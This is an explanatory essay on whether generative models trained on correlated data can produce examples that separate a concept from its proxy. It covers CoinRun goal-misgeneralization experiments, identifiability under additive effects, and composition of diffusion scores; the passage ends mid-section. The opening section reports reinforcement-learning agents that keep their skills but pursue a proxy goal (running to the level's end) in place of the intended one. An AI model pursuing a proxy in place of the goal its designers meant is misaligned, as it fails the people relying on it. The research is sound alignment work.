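# Whether generative models trained on correlated data can produce decorrelated examples

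## Concepts, proxies and the circularity argument

A generative model is a program that learns from examples, such as photographs or texts, and produces new ones of the same kind. In most collections of examples, some properties go together. Pictures of water birds, for instance, mostly have water in them. The *concept* is the property that people want a learner to track. A *proxy* is a different property that accompanies the concept in the training data, so a learner could track it instead and do just as well on that data. A *decorrelated example* has one but not the other. Such examples are useful because a person who labels one reveals which property matters. They are often missing from the data, so it matters whether a generative model could supply them after learning from data in which concept and proxy go together.

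The best-known demonstration of the problem uses CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how trained agents cope with unfamiliar levels. A character starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin brings reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on this game by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error at collecting reward. Training used 100,000 procedurally generated levels and 200 million time steps, and the coin, worth 10 points, was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents with the coin at a random reachable spot.

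The agents still dodged and jumped competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but doesn't pursue the intended goal.

An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the success rate needs a baseline. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, against 55.50% for a script that only cycled through three rightward moves. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin may have attracted them slightly. However, the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave much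 the same estimate with a coin in view as without one. When the end wall was permeable, the character went straight through it all 114 times it got there, which fits "move right" better than "get to the wall".

When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably, and larger shares helped further. The share needed varies between games. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games with similar proxies. With standard training, concept and proxy had to differ in about 10% of levels in two of the games, and in about 1% in the third.

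### Why more of the same data does not help

Write R for the reward "get the coin" and R′ for the reward "reach the end". In every level with the coin at the end, the two pay out together. Suppose an observer holds some initial odds between them and then sees data D. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

P(R | D) / P(R′ | D) = [P(D | R) / P(D | R′)] × [P(R) / P(R′)]

Each ordinary level is equally probable under R and R′, so even a million of them leave the odds unchanged. Now suppose one level has the coin in the middle, and a person judges whether a run that skips the coin and reaches the end deserves the reward. If people answer such questions wrongly 5% of the time, that one answer shifts the odds by a factor of 0.95/0.05, or 19.

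Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level *non-distinguishing* when every policy (rule for choosing actions) that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such levels can never push an agent away from pursuing the proxy optimally, so what the agent learns depends on something other than the reward. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, point to chance and to the network's inductive biases, its built-in leanings toward some solutions.

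Those leanings don't reliably match what people meant. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) also trained maze agents to reach coloured shapes, but found that shape usually influenced the agents' later choices more strongly than colour.

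One label is enough for a person choosing between two written-down goals, but a few levels with moved coins may not be enough for standard training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can still count as near-optimal if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall from the best possible return that training allows (with returns scaled between 0 and 1).

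Armstrong and colleagues took the second route. Their method, a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI, derived two candidate rewards and could show a person one picture for each. The person's choice between them provides one bit of information. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of test levels. But the agent had first explored, without reward, 50 levels in which the coin had been moved, so the method did not have to generate the decorrelated scenes.

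A decorrelated example is also limited because it distinguishes only between goals that call for different behavior in that example. Placing a coin in the middle of a level distinguishes "get the coin" from "move right", but does little to distinguish "move right" from "move to the wall".

### Two shapes and two colours

In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) illustrate the problem with coloured shapes. A classifier learns to sort red squares from blue circles and is then given a blue square. The blue square belongs with the red squares if the task was to sort by shape, but with the blue circles if it was to sort by colour.

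The four *combinations*, or cells, each pair one shape with one colour. Training data can fill the cells in three ways that matter. The counts below are invented for a set of 1,000 pictures.

| Kind of correlation | Red square | Blue circle | Red circle | Blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalanced | 475 | 475 | 25 | 25 |
| Partial | 400 | 400 | 200 | 0 |
| Full | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

In *imbalanced* data every combination occurs, but some are rare. In *partially correlated* data some combinations are missing. In *fully correlated* data each colour occurs with only one shape, as the coin occurred with only one position in CoinRun. *CoInD* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) calls the first two cases non-uniform and partial support. It also requires that every combination in the training data differ from some other combination there in only one attribute. The partial row of the table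 meets that condition, because a red circle differs from a red square only in shape. The full row fails it, because a red square and a blue circle differ in both colour and shape. Success on partially correlated data is therefore weak evidence that a model would succeed on fully correlated data.

The two cases also differ in what they leave undetermined. In the partial row, a label on one red circle is enough to show whether the concept is shape or colour, and the only gap is the blue square, which the generator has no examples of. In the full row, the data don't determine which concept the person means or what the missing pictures look like.

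Nothing in the pictures identifies shape as the concept and colour as the proxy. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, gives the example of bird classification, where the background is irrelevant when classifying birds by anatomy but relevant when classifying them by habitat. The survey adds that the strength of a correlation does not determine whether it is spurious, and that even a perfect correlation can be spurious.

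### Choosing an example or making one

If the pool of unlabelled data contains a few blue squares, the easiest course is to find one and ask about it. This is active learning, in which a model picks the examples a person should label, typically those it is least confident about. Tamkin and colleagues tried it on photographs of birds in which 95% of the backgrounds matched the type of bird. Networks pretrained on a large image collection picked the mismatched pictures far more often than chance. They ended up 11 percentage points more accurate than networks trained on randomly picked examples, and matched those networks' final accuracy with a fifth of the labels. Networks without pretraining gained nothing or did worse.

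Selection can fail even when the pool contains the right examples. Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026) show this with a two-dimensional toy problem in *Active Learning of Robust Models*. When the two features are highly correlated, the classifier relies partly on the proxy and becomes confidently wrong over a large region. A rule that queries uncertain cases therefore skips that region. The researchers also note that it is impossible to tell from the inputs alone which feature is the concept, because both predict the label.

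Under full correlation, the pool contains no example that separates the concept from its proxy, so someone has to make one. In a game this can be easy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a training method that makes random edits to existing levels and keeps the ones on which the agent falls furthest short. The method could prevent goal misgeneralization even when the original training set had no distinguishing levels, provided the edits could create them. However, the people who wrote the edits knew that the cheese and the corner are separate things. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, instead used a learned generative model to synthesize situations for a person to judge. Photographs, X-rays and prose have no level editor, so a learned generator is the natural candidate there.

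### The circularity argument

The objection to using such a generator is that it learned from the data that caused the trouble. Set out in full, with a mark on the premises that experiments can test:

1. In the training data, the concept and the proxy always occur together.
2. The generator saw only those data. *(Open to evidence.)*
3. Unless something else informs it, a generator reproduces the combinations it saw. *(Open to evidence.)*
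4. Nothing else informs it. *(Open to evidence.)*

Conclusion: the generator cannot produce an example that has the concept without the proxy, or the proxy without the concept.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (Reddy, 2022) makes a milder claim. Adding counterfactual images (here, pictures with one attribute changed) to the training data can break a classifier's dependence on a proxy, but producing those images becomes more difficult, rather than impossible, as the confounding in the data increases.

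Premise 2 is false for many generators in use. If a model was first trained on a large, varied dataset, that dataset may have included blue squares even if the correlated data doesn't, although large text-to-image models still make mistakes with unusual combinations. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) adapts general-purpose image models to X-rays. Adding the altered X-rays from these models to a biased training set made a diagnostic model rely less on the biased signal.

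The evidence on premise 3 is mixed. Gaudi and colleagues found that diffusion models, a leading kind of image generator, reproduce the dependencies in their training data and do badly on missing combinations. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) reports the same result but presents the same method, so it adds little independent support. Against the premise, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues trained diffusion models on fully correlated data and still obtained some new combinations at certain stages of training (*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, 2023). Another medical study, *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026), trained generators on chest X-rays with an artificial link between sex and disease. The generated images improved a disease classifier at every level of bias tested. If the bias is not total, though,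 the data still contain some examples of each combination, which is the easier, imbalanced case.

As for premise 4, a generator's behaviour depends on its network design, the training objective and the request, as well as on the data. Gaudi and colleagues' objective includes their own assumption that the attributes vary independently. This assumption is information about the world that did not come from the pictures.

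The conclusion is also stronger than the practical worry requires. A generator that fails on most requests for a blue square is still useful if it sometimes succeeds and somebody can recognise the successes.

### How a diffusion model works

Much of the evidence comes from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. Training repeats one small exercise. Take a picture x from the training set and pick a noise level t between 0 (clean) and 1 (pure noise). Mix the picture with random noise ε:

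z_t = α_t x + σ_t ε

Here α_t shrinks toward 0 as t rises, so the picture fades into the noise. The network receives z_t and t and outputs x̂, an estimate of the clean picture x. The training loss is the squared difference between x and x̂, weighted according to the noise level, and each training step adjusts the network to reduce this loss.

The best possible guess, by this measure, is the average of all the clean pictures that could lie behind z_t, weighted by how probable each one is. That average also fixes the *score*, the gradient of the log probability of the noisy data, which points toward more probable pictures:

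score(z_t) = (α_t x̂ − z_t) / σ_t²

Learning to denoise and learning the score are thus the same task.

To make the model produce something in particular, its builders add *conditioning*: the network receives a label or a text prompt c along with the noisy picture. In the common variant known as classifier-free guidance, they hide the label in some of the training steps, so that one network learns the score both with and without it. When generating, they exaggerate the difference by a weight w, usually above 1:

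guided score = score(z_t) + w × [score(z_t | c) − score(z_t)]

Sampling runs the process in reverse. The program begins with pure noise, asks the network for its guess x̂, and moves to a slightly lower noise level s. Scimeca and colleagues use the following rule for the move:

z_s = α_s x̂ + σ_s (z_t − α_t x̂) / σ_t

The fraction is the network's implied estimate of the noise. Each step therefore mixes the guessed picture with a smaller share of the guessed noise, until only a picture remains after many steps.

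Suppose the conditioning has two parts, one for colour and one for shape, and the model trained on the fully correlated row of the table. "Blue" appeared only with "circle" and "red" only with "square", so the network could have learned to infer both properties from either part. Given "blue" and "square", a pair that never occurred in training, one network may produce a blue square and another a blue circle, even if their training losses are identical.

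## What correlated data determine about unseen combinations

A training objective scores a generator only on the combinations in the training data. Its implications for the missing combinations depend on whether the generator receives labels.

### Training with and without labels

A generator without labels can be trained on fully correlated data, half red squares and half blue circles. Maximum likelihood, a standard training objective, favors generators that give the training pictures high probability. Probabilities add up to 1, so any probability given to blue squares or red circles is taken from the pictures that do occur. If the generator gives these missing combinations a total probability of ε and otherwise matches the data, its average log probability for training pictures falls short of the best possible value by −log(1 − ε), which is about 0.01 when ε is 1% and 0.11 when ε is 10%.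 The shortfall disappears only when ε = 0, so a perfect fit gives the missing combinations probability zero, and any blue square the generator produces is an error under the training objective. A diffusion model that learns the score exactly also gives them probability zero, because following the exact score reproduces the training distribution.

This reasoning would also rule out every new picture, including new red squares, if applied to a finite set of training pictures, so it is a weaker objection to unseen combinations than it seems. The ideal denoiser for 1,000 pictures averages over those pictures, so sampling leads back to one of them. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* also attributes memorization to the maximum-likelihood objective. A generator that produces anything new has not fully met its objective, so it is more useful to ask which errors it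 makes.

With labels, the objective is a weighted sum over them:

L = Σ_c p(c) L_c

Here p(c) is the share of training examples with label c, and L_c is the average loss on those examples. The share for "blue square" is zero, so that term drops out. The training loss would be the same whether the generator returned a blue square, a blue circle or random static for this label. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues write the loss of a classifier in the same form in *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024). A classifier trained in the usual way to name the combination in a picture gives absent combinations zero probability, whereas the labelled generator's objective doesn't penalize them.

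### A worked example with four means

Each picture is described by two numbers, which measure how blue and how round it is, but the generator isn't told what they measure. Suppose the training data contain three of the four cells, this time leaving out the blue circle, and the pictures in each cell have the following average position.

| | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |
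| Blue | (3, 0) | missing |

If the effects of colour and shape add, the means of three colour-shape combinations determine the fourth. For example, if red squares have mean (0, 0), changing red to blue adds (3, 0), and changing square to circle adds (0, 2), then blue circles must have mean (3, 2).

A model with an interaction adds an extra shift g only when a picture is both blue and a circle. No training picture is both, so every value of g fits the three cells equally well. The fourth mean is (3, 2) if g = (0, 0), but (3, 0) if g = (0, −2), in which case the generator produces a blue square for the prompt "blue circle".

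Under full correlation, only the red squares at (0, 0) and the blue circles at (3, 2) remain. Here even additivity isn't enough. Call the colour effect u and the shape effect v. The data require only that u + v = (3, 2), and infinitely many pairs satisfy this. Four of them are:

| Colour effect u | Shape effect v | Result for "blue square" | Result for "red circle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (0, 2) | blue square | red circle |
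| (3, 2) | (0, 0) | blue circle | red square |
| (0, 0) | (3, 2) | red square | blue circle |
| (1.5, 1) | (1.5, 1) | halfway between the training cells | halfway between the training cells |

In the second row the generator takes both properties from the colour label, and in the third it takes both from the shape label. All four behaviours fit the training data perfectly.

The data determine the sum of the two missing means, which must be (3, 2). One red circle at the average position, (0, 2), would determine v and therefore u. Under additivity, such a decorrelated example of one kind is enough to work out the mean of the other.

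### When additive effects fill the table

The same reasoning works for any number of colours and shapes. Draw a dot for each colour and each shape, and a line between a colour and a shape whenever the training data contain that combination. Suppose the mean of every cell is the sum of a colour effect and a shape effect:

m(i, j) = a_i + b_j

If lines lead from colour i to shape j, perhaps through other colours and shapes, then adding and subtracting the cells along the way gives the mean of cell (i, j). In the example the path runs from blue to square to red to circle:

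m(blue, circle) = m(blue, square) − m(red, square) + m(red, circle)

Suppose instead that no path connects colour i to shape j. We can add any constant k to the effects of all colours in the part of the graph that contains i, and subtract k from the effects of all shapes in that part. Every observed cell keeps its mean, because its colour and shape lie in the same part. But the mean of cell (i, j) shifts by k, so the data cannot determine it. Under additivity, the observed cells therefore determine the whole table if and only if the graph is connected. With two colours and two shapes, any three observed cells form a connected graph, while full correlation leaves two separate parts, red–square and blue–circle.

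Economists rely on the same condition when they split wages into a worker's part and a firm's part, treating each job as a line between a worker and a firm. *Complementarities in Sparse Two-Sided Interaction Models* (2025) uses the same shift by a constant to show that the worker and firm effects are undetermined when the graph is in separate pieces. *Ridge Estimation of High Dimensional Two-Way Fixed Effect Regression* (2026) states that estimation needs one arbitrary reference point for each connected piece.

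Mahajan and colleagues prove a version for machine learning, and credit an earlier connectedness condition to Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma. In their example, a six-by-six table has two connected pieces. Every pairing of row and column values within a piece can be worked out. They also construct models that fit the training data perfectly but are wrong about pairings across the pieces. With more than two attributes, the exact condition is algebraic. Each combination is represented as a string of zeros and ones, with one position for each attribute value, and the missing combination's string must be a weighted sum of observed strings, with weights that add up to 1.

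A table can be connected even if most of its cells are unobserved. With d colours and d shapes, 2d − 1 well-chosen cells are enough to connect it. For example, if ten colours and ten shapes are perfectly correlated, the data cover ten cells, none connected to another. Observing nine more cells can connect them all, and additivity then determines the remaining 81.

Connectedness is a stronger requirement than Gaudi and colleagues' condition that every observed combination have a neighbour that differs in one attribute. For example, a dataset with four colours and four shapes might contain every pairing of the first two colours with the first two shapes, every pairing of the other two colours with the other two shapes, and no others. Every observed combination has such a neighbour, but the graph has two separate pieces and additivity determines none of the eight missing cells. The two conditions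 are equivalent in a two-by-two table in which every value occurs, the case that *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* tested.

Whether the effects really add is a separate matter, and the data may not be able to show it. *Exact Inference in Fixed-Effect Regressions with Concentrated Identifying Variation* (2026) proves that the comparisons from which all additive effects cancel are exactly the cycles of the graph, the paths that return to their starting point. The smallest cycle between different cells needs a full block of four:

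m(red, square) − m(blue, square) − m(red, circle) + m(blue, circle)

If the effects add, the alternating sum around a cycle of four cells is zero. If one of the four cells is missing, there is no cycle, so additivity can't be tested. A d × d table with only 2d − 1 connected cells has no cycles either, so additivity determines every missing cell but can't be checked anywhere in the table. A larger table with some complete blocks allows a check on those blocks, which gives indirect evidence about the rest.

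Assumptions other than additivity can also determine unseen combinations. *Complementarities in Sparse Two-Sided Interaction Models* studies effects a and b that combine as a + b + βab, and shows that a connected graph again determines the effects. But the predicted mean of an unseen combination depends on β. For example, if the three known means are 0, 3 and 2, the fourth is 5 + 6β. Three cells aren't enough to determine β, so the modeller has to know it or assume it.

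### From means to whole pictures

A generator needs the full distribution of pictures in a cell, and the mean is only one feature of it. Mahajan and colleagues make the corresponding assumption about probabilities. In what they call an additive energy distribution, the log probability of a picture x is a sum of one term for each attribute, plus a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The missing cell then follows from the other three:

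log p(x | blue, circle) = log p(x | blue, square) + log p(x | red, circle) − log p(x | red, square) + constant

If each cell is a bell curve of the same width around its mean, this formula gives a bell curve around (3, 2), as in the worked example. The assumption allows much more than bell curves, since each term can be almost any function of the picture. Mahajan and colleagues prove that a model of this form that matches the training cells exactly also matches every cell that the connectedness condition allows. The same assumption lets diffusion models combine the scores of separate attributes.

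The researchers used the formula for classification. They removed one combination at a time from the training data of standard datasets and measured accuracy on the combination with the lowest accuracy. For water birds and land birds on two kinds of background, this averaged 43.0% with ordinary training and 78.7% with their method. For hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the figures were 39.0% and 81.8%. On a dataset with 60 classes and six contexts, the improvement was smaller, from 35.3% to 40.3%. Additive energy thus seems to describe some real photographs well enough to be useful. But the networks had been pretrained on other images, which may have included the missing combinations, and the researchers left generators for future work.

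### Finding the parts without labels

The discussion so far has assumed that the attributes are labelled. Without labels, a learner must also discover that colour and shape are separate properties. A *disentangled* representation describes a picture with numbers that each track one property. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that unlabelled data alone can't identify such a representation.

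Their theorem assumes at least two continuous properties that vary independently. It proves that infinitely many alternative descriptions produce exactly the same distribution of pictures, even though every number in them mixes all the properties. For example, if two independent properties both follow the standard bell curve, plotting them gives a round cloud of points. Turning the axes by 45 degrees leaves the cloud unchanged, but each new axis mixes both properties, so the original axes can't be identified from the cloud alone.

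Independent properties should be the easier case, because the concept and its proxy then often occur without each other. The theorem doesn't cover correlated properties, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for them. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good models without labels. They conclude that disentangling requires built-in assumptions about the model, and data that match those assumptions.

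Labels help when they vary separately. Under full correlation, "blue" and "circle" always appear together, so they work as a single label and give no information about which aspect of the picture is the colour.

### Two theorems about recombination

One way round the impossibility result is to restrict how the model draws pictures. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, study a decoder, the part of a model that turns a description into a picture, which draws each object separately and adds the results pixel by pixel. Their theorem needs no labels, but it has several conditions:

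- True pictures arise as such a sum, and each picture corresponds to exactly one description.
- The drawing functions are smooth and sufficiently curved (a purely linear decoder fails).
- The training descriptions fill a region without breaks, rather than a line or isolated points.
- The model reconstructs the training pictures perfectly.

Under these conditions, the model separates the objects correctly and can draw every combination of the states each object had in training, including combinations that never appeared there. This is called *Cartesian-product extrapolation*.

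They tested this with pictures of two balls that move up and down. In training, the balls were never both in the upper half. The additive decoder could still draw both balls high, while an ordinary decoder with a small training error could not. On pictures with both balls high, a score for how well the learned numbers tracked the true heights averaged 89.5 out of 100 for the additive decoder and 73.7 for the ordinary one. The average includes a few failed runs among the ten. When the training heights fell into two separate regions, the additive decoder did worse, as the theorem would suggest.

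Real images easily break these conditions. If one object hides part of another, the picture isn't the sum of two separate drawings. Lachapelle and colleagues also note that some recombinations make no sense, such as two balls in the same place. And the colour and shape of a single object don't add in pixels. Adding a red square to a blue circle on a black background, then subtracting a red circle that fits inside the square, gives a blue disc with red corners around it instead of a blue square. The same sum gave the right answer in the worked example because the two numbers there measured blueness and roundness. Additivity has to hold in the description that the model uses.

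Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, allow objects to hide one another. They assume that each component produces its own intermediate image and that a rule, which the model must know in advance, combines these images. Training supplies the true description of every picture. The training data must include every state of each component, in enough different combinations to show all its effects. For example, each pixel of an object at the back must be visible at least once. Under these conditions and some technical ones, such as smoothness, a model that matches the training pictures exactly also matches every recombination.

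In the main experiment, one of two small shapes always stayed close to a base state while the other varied freely. Fit was measured by R², where 1 is perfect and a negative value means a worse fit than always guessing the average picture.

| Model and training data | R² on training combinations | R² on all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, one shape near its base state | 0.948 | −0.500 |
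| Network with the combination rule built in, same data | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Same network, strongly correlated shapes with some freedom | 0.954 | 0.945 |

The single network had seen the same pictures and fitted them almost as well, so its failure on new combinations came from its lack of structure. In the third row, the properties of the two shapes stayed close but not identical throughout training. Wiedemer and colleagues then tightened the correlation until parts of the rear shape were never visible, and the fit over all combinations dropped to 0.589. A different combination rule that violates their visibility condition still gave 0.979, so the conditions are sufficient for success but not necessary.

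Both theorems hold even when continuous properties are strongly correlated, because small departures from the pattern show what each property does by itself. Neither covers perfect correlation, where the training examples lie on a line or at isolated points. In photographs, a shadow that one object casts on another breaks the second theorem's separation into components, unless the rule of combination accounts for it. Wiedemer and colleagues point out that in language, nobody knows this rule in advance.

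Later work replaces these assumptions with others. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) treats text-image pairs as the product of a layered network of causes, each with few connections. It gives conditions under which a model can recover the individual concepts and the links between them. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) offers a more general test. If two models agree on every observed condition, they also agree on an unseen condition exactly when the equations relating their parts extend to it. Additive effects pass this test when the table is connected but fail when it splits into two separate pieces.

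### What this does to the circularity argument

Premise 3 of the circularity argument is that a generator reproduces the combinations in its training data unless it has another source of information. This is true of a generator that has no labels and fits its data perfectly. For a generator with labels but no blue squares in its training data, the objective gives no more reason to expect a blue circle than a blue square in response to "blue square". The premise therefore needs evidence about what networks tend to do in such cases.

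The argument now depends heavily on premise 4, that nothing else informs the generator. If one combination is missing and the others are connected through shared values, the data and a correct assumption about structure together determine the missing one. If the attributes are fully correlated, the data can't separate them, even with a general assumption such as additivity. Separating them requires a more specific assumption or at least one decorrelated example.

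Suppose the model in the worked example is designed so that each label changes only one of the two numbers, and the labels change different ones. Then only two of the infinitely many splits remain. In one, colour adds (3, 0) and shape adds (0, 2). In the other, colour adds (0, 2) and shape adds (3, 0), so a request for "blue square" yields a red circle and a request for "red circle" yields a blue square. Either way, the generator produces both decorrelated pictures, though it may give them the wrong names. A person can correct the names by looking at the pictures, and the pictures are what matter for finding out which property people care about.

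But the design must use the right two numbers. A design whose axes lie at 45 degrees to blueness and roundness fits the training data just as well, but one of its two splits puts the "blue square" at (2.5, 2.5), close to a blue circle.

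## How diffusion models combine attributes, and how correlation spoils it

If a diffusion model's training data contains no blue squares, a user can still ask for one by supplying both labels together, or by computing separate scores for "blue" and "square" and combining them with a formula. The second method needs training examples of each attribute but none of the pair, so it seems to get around the missing combination. Whether it works depends on which images the network learned each attribute from.

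### Adding the scores of separate parts

The formula for diffusion models comes from Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a picture x given attributes A and B is proportional to p(x) × p(A, B | x). Now suppose that A and B are *conditionally independent* given the picture, so that p(A, B | x) = p(A | x) p(B | x). In other words, a person who can already see the picture learns nothing about its shape from hearing its colour. Bayes' rule also makes p(A | x) proportional to p(x | A) / p(x), and the same goes for B. Substituting both gives

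p(x | A, B) ∝ p(x | A) p(x | B) / p(x)

Taking the logarithm and then the gradient turns the products into sums:

score(x | A and B) = score(x | A) + score(x | B) − score(x)

One network can compute all three terms if it is trained with one or both labels sometimes hidden. Liu and colleagues also weight each attribute's contribution, and with a single attribute their rule is the same as classifier-free guidance.

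The rule was tested on computer-rendered scenes of one to five objects. Each training label gave the position of only one object, but the test requests specified positions for up to three. A classifier judged 86.42% of the pictures correct for one object, 59.20% for two and 31.36% for three. The best earlier method scored 70.54%, 28.22% and 7.34%. The rule can therefore meet requests longer than any label in training. But if each object had independently come out right 86.42% of the time, about 75% of the two-object pictures and 65% of the three-object pictures would have been correct, so combining the scores introduced additional errors.

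Separate objects in separate places are easy to combine. The rule failed on a request for an object with a dog's fur and a sofa's shape, and Liu and colleagues found that such failures usually happen when the objects are in the centre of the picture. The colour and shape of a single object conflict in the same way, because both must be drawn in the same pixels.

### Excluding an attribute

A person who wants a decorrelated example might instead ask for a circle that isn't blue. Liu and colleagues' rule for this subtracts the unwanted part:

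score(x | A and not B) = score(x) + score(x | A) − score(x | B)

The negation rule treats p(not B | x) as proportional to 1 / p(B | x), when the true value is 1 − p(B | x). Both expressions fall as B becomes more evident in the picture, but at different rates. A request also needs to include something the picture should have, because negation alone is vague. The opposite of "dark", for instance, could be a bright picture or random noise.

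Alesiani, Warrell and colleagues derive the exact rule in *Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models* (2026). It multiplies B's contribution by −π/(1 − π), where π is the probability that the noisy picture will end up showing B. The approximation always uses −1, so the two agree only at π = 1/2. When π is 0.1, the exact weight is about −0.11, and a picture with little sign of blue is pushed only slightly away from it. When π is 0.9, the weight is −9, and small errors in estimating π become large errors in the score. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) describes an earlier method, Dynamic Negative Guidance, that scales its push by the same odds, π/(1 − π).

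Alesiani and colleagues' framework, LogDiff, also covers "or", and formulas that mix all three operations. It is exact if the parts joined by "and" are conditionally independent and the parts joined by "or" are either conditionally independent or mutually exclusive. On coloured handwritten digits, it raised the success rate for "or" requests with mutually exclusive parts from 77.0% to 98.0%. For "not", the cruder rule did slightly better, at 99.5% against 96.5%. On photographs of celebrities, the exact "not" rule did better, at 80% against 75%, and produced more realistic pictures by a standard measure. For "and", both methods scored 80.4%, because the exact rule is the same sum that Liu and colleagues used. The exactness applies only to how the parts are combined, so the result can still be wrong if the parts are wrong.

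### How the parts carry the correlation

When training hides the label for B, the network learns to match all the training pictures with label A, whatever else they show. Gaudi and colleagues write the distribution that a perfectly trained model learns as

p_train(x | A) = Σ_B p(x | A, B) p_train(B | A)

If A and B varied independently, the weights in this sum would be p(B). In correlated data they are p_train(B | A), so what the network learns about A includes the correlation.

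A collection of photographs might contain blond men, non-blond men and non-blond women, but no blond women. Every picture labelled "blond" shows a man, so the score for "blond" is the score for blond men. Likewise, the score for "woman" is the score for non-blond women. Adding the two scores pulls samples toward both blond men and non-blond women. More accurate training doesn't help, because these scores are the correct solution to the training objective.

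Gaudi and colleagues work this out for four bell curves at the corners of a square. The first attribute sets the horizontal position to −1 or +1, and the second sets the vertical position in the same way. The training data omit the corner (+1, +1), so the first attribute is +1 only at (+1, −1), and the second is +1 only at (−1, +1). The summed scores produce a blob between these two corners and nothing at the missing one.

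Suppose the attributes are fully correlated, so that only (−1, −1) and (+1, +1) occur, and someone requests (+1, −1). The two parts are then the two training curves, p₁ and p₂, and the rule gives a density proportional to p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂), which peaks at (0, 0), halfway between them. A request for (−1, +1) gives the same density, and so the same in-between pictures. Negation also fails, because if "circle" and "blue" always occur together, their scores are identical and cancel in the subtraction rule for "circle and not blue". Only the unconditional score remains, so the generator returns an ordinary mixture of its training examples.

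The independence condition can fail for noisy pictures even when clean ones satisfy it. In a clear picture of a blue circle, "blue" and "circle" each have probability 1, and so does the pair. Sampling starts from pure noise, which contains no information about either attribute, so the probabilities are the frequencies in the training data. If that data is half red squares and half blue circles, "blue" and "circle" each have probability 1/2. The product is 1/4, but the pair has probability 1/2.

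The same problem can arise outside diffusion. *Controllable Image Generation with Composed Parallel Token Prediction* (2026) composes models that build pictures from discrete tokens, and notes that biases in the training data can violate the assumption its method relies on.

### Measurements on coloured digits

Gaudi and colleagues measured the damage on Coloured MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in ten colours. They made three training sets:

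- In the uniform set, all 100 combinations of digit and colour were equally common.
- In the non-uniform set, each digit had two favoured colours, with about a quarter of its pictures each, and the other eight colours had about 6% each.
- In the partial set, each digit came in only two colours, except for the 9, which came in one. This leaves 19 of the 100 combinations.

*Conformity* is the share of generated pictures that show the requested attributes, as judged here by a classifier. For the partial set, the researchers requested only combinations that were missing from training.

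| Measure | Uniform data | Non-uniform data | Partial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity with the full label | 99.98% | 99.98% | 33.14% |
| Conformity with summed parts | 98.15% | 86.10% | 7.40% |
| Divergence | 0.16 | 0.30 | 2.75 |

The last row measures how far the model departs from conditional independence. A diffusion model can double as a classifier: add noise to a picture, have the network remove it under each candidate label, and assign higher probability to the labels that leave smaller errors. Gaudi and colleagues did this once with pairs of labels, which gives a distribution P over pairs. They did it again with single labels and multiplied the results, which gives a distribution Q. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the two through their average M = (P + Q)/2:

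JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The result is zero when P and Q are identical and normally can't exceed 1 bit. A value of 2.75 must therefore be on some other scale, so the order of the figures is more informative than their size.

With non-uniform data, using the full label still worked almost perfectly, and only summing the parts worked less well. The full label is therefore the better choice when the data contain a few examples of the desired combination. With partial data, both methods did badly, and summing did much worse. Training a separate model for each attribute hardly helped (10.85%), because each model still learned its attribute from the correlated pictures.

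The partial set's 19 combinations link all the digits and colours in a single chain, so they would determine the other 81 if digit and colour were assumed to contribute additively. Ordinary training didn't impose that assumption, but a third of the full-label requests for unseen combinations still succeeded. Gaudi and colleagues regard such successes as accidental, but accidental successes are enough for someone who needs only a few decorrelated examples.

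### CoInD's penalty for dependence

CoInD, the remedy that Gaudi and colleagues propose, changes the training. It adds a penalty whenever the score for a pair of labels differs from the sum of its parts:

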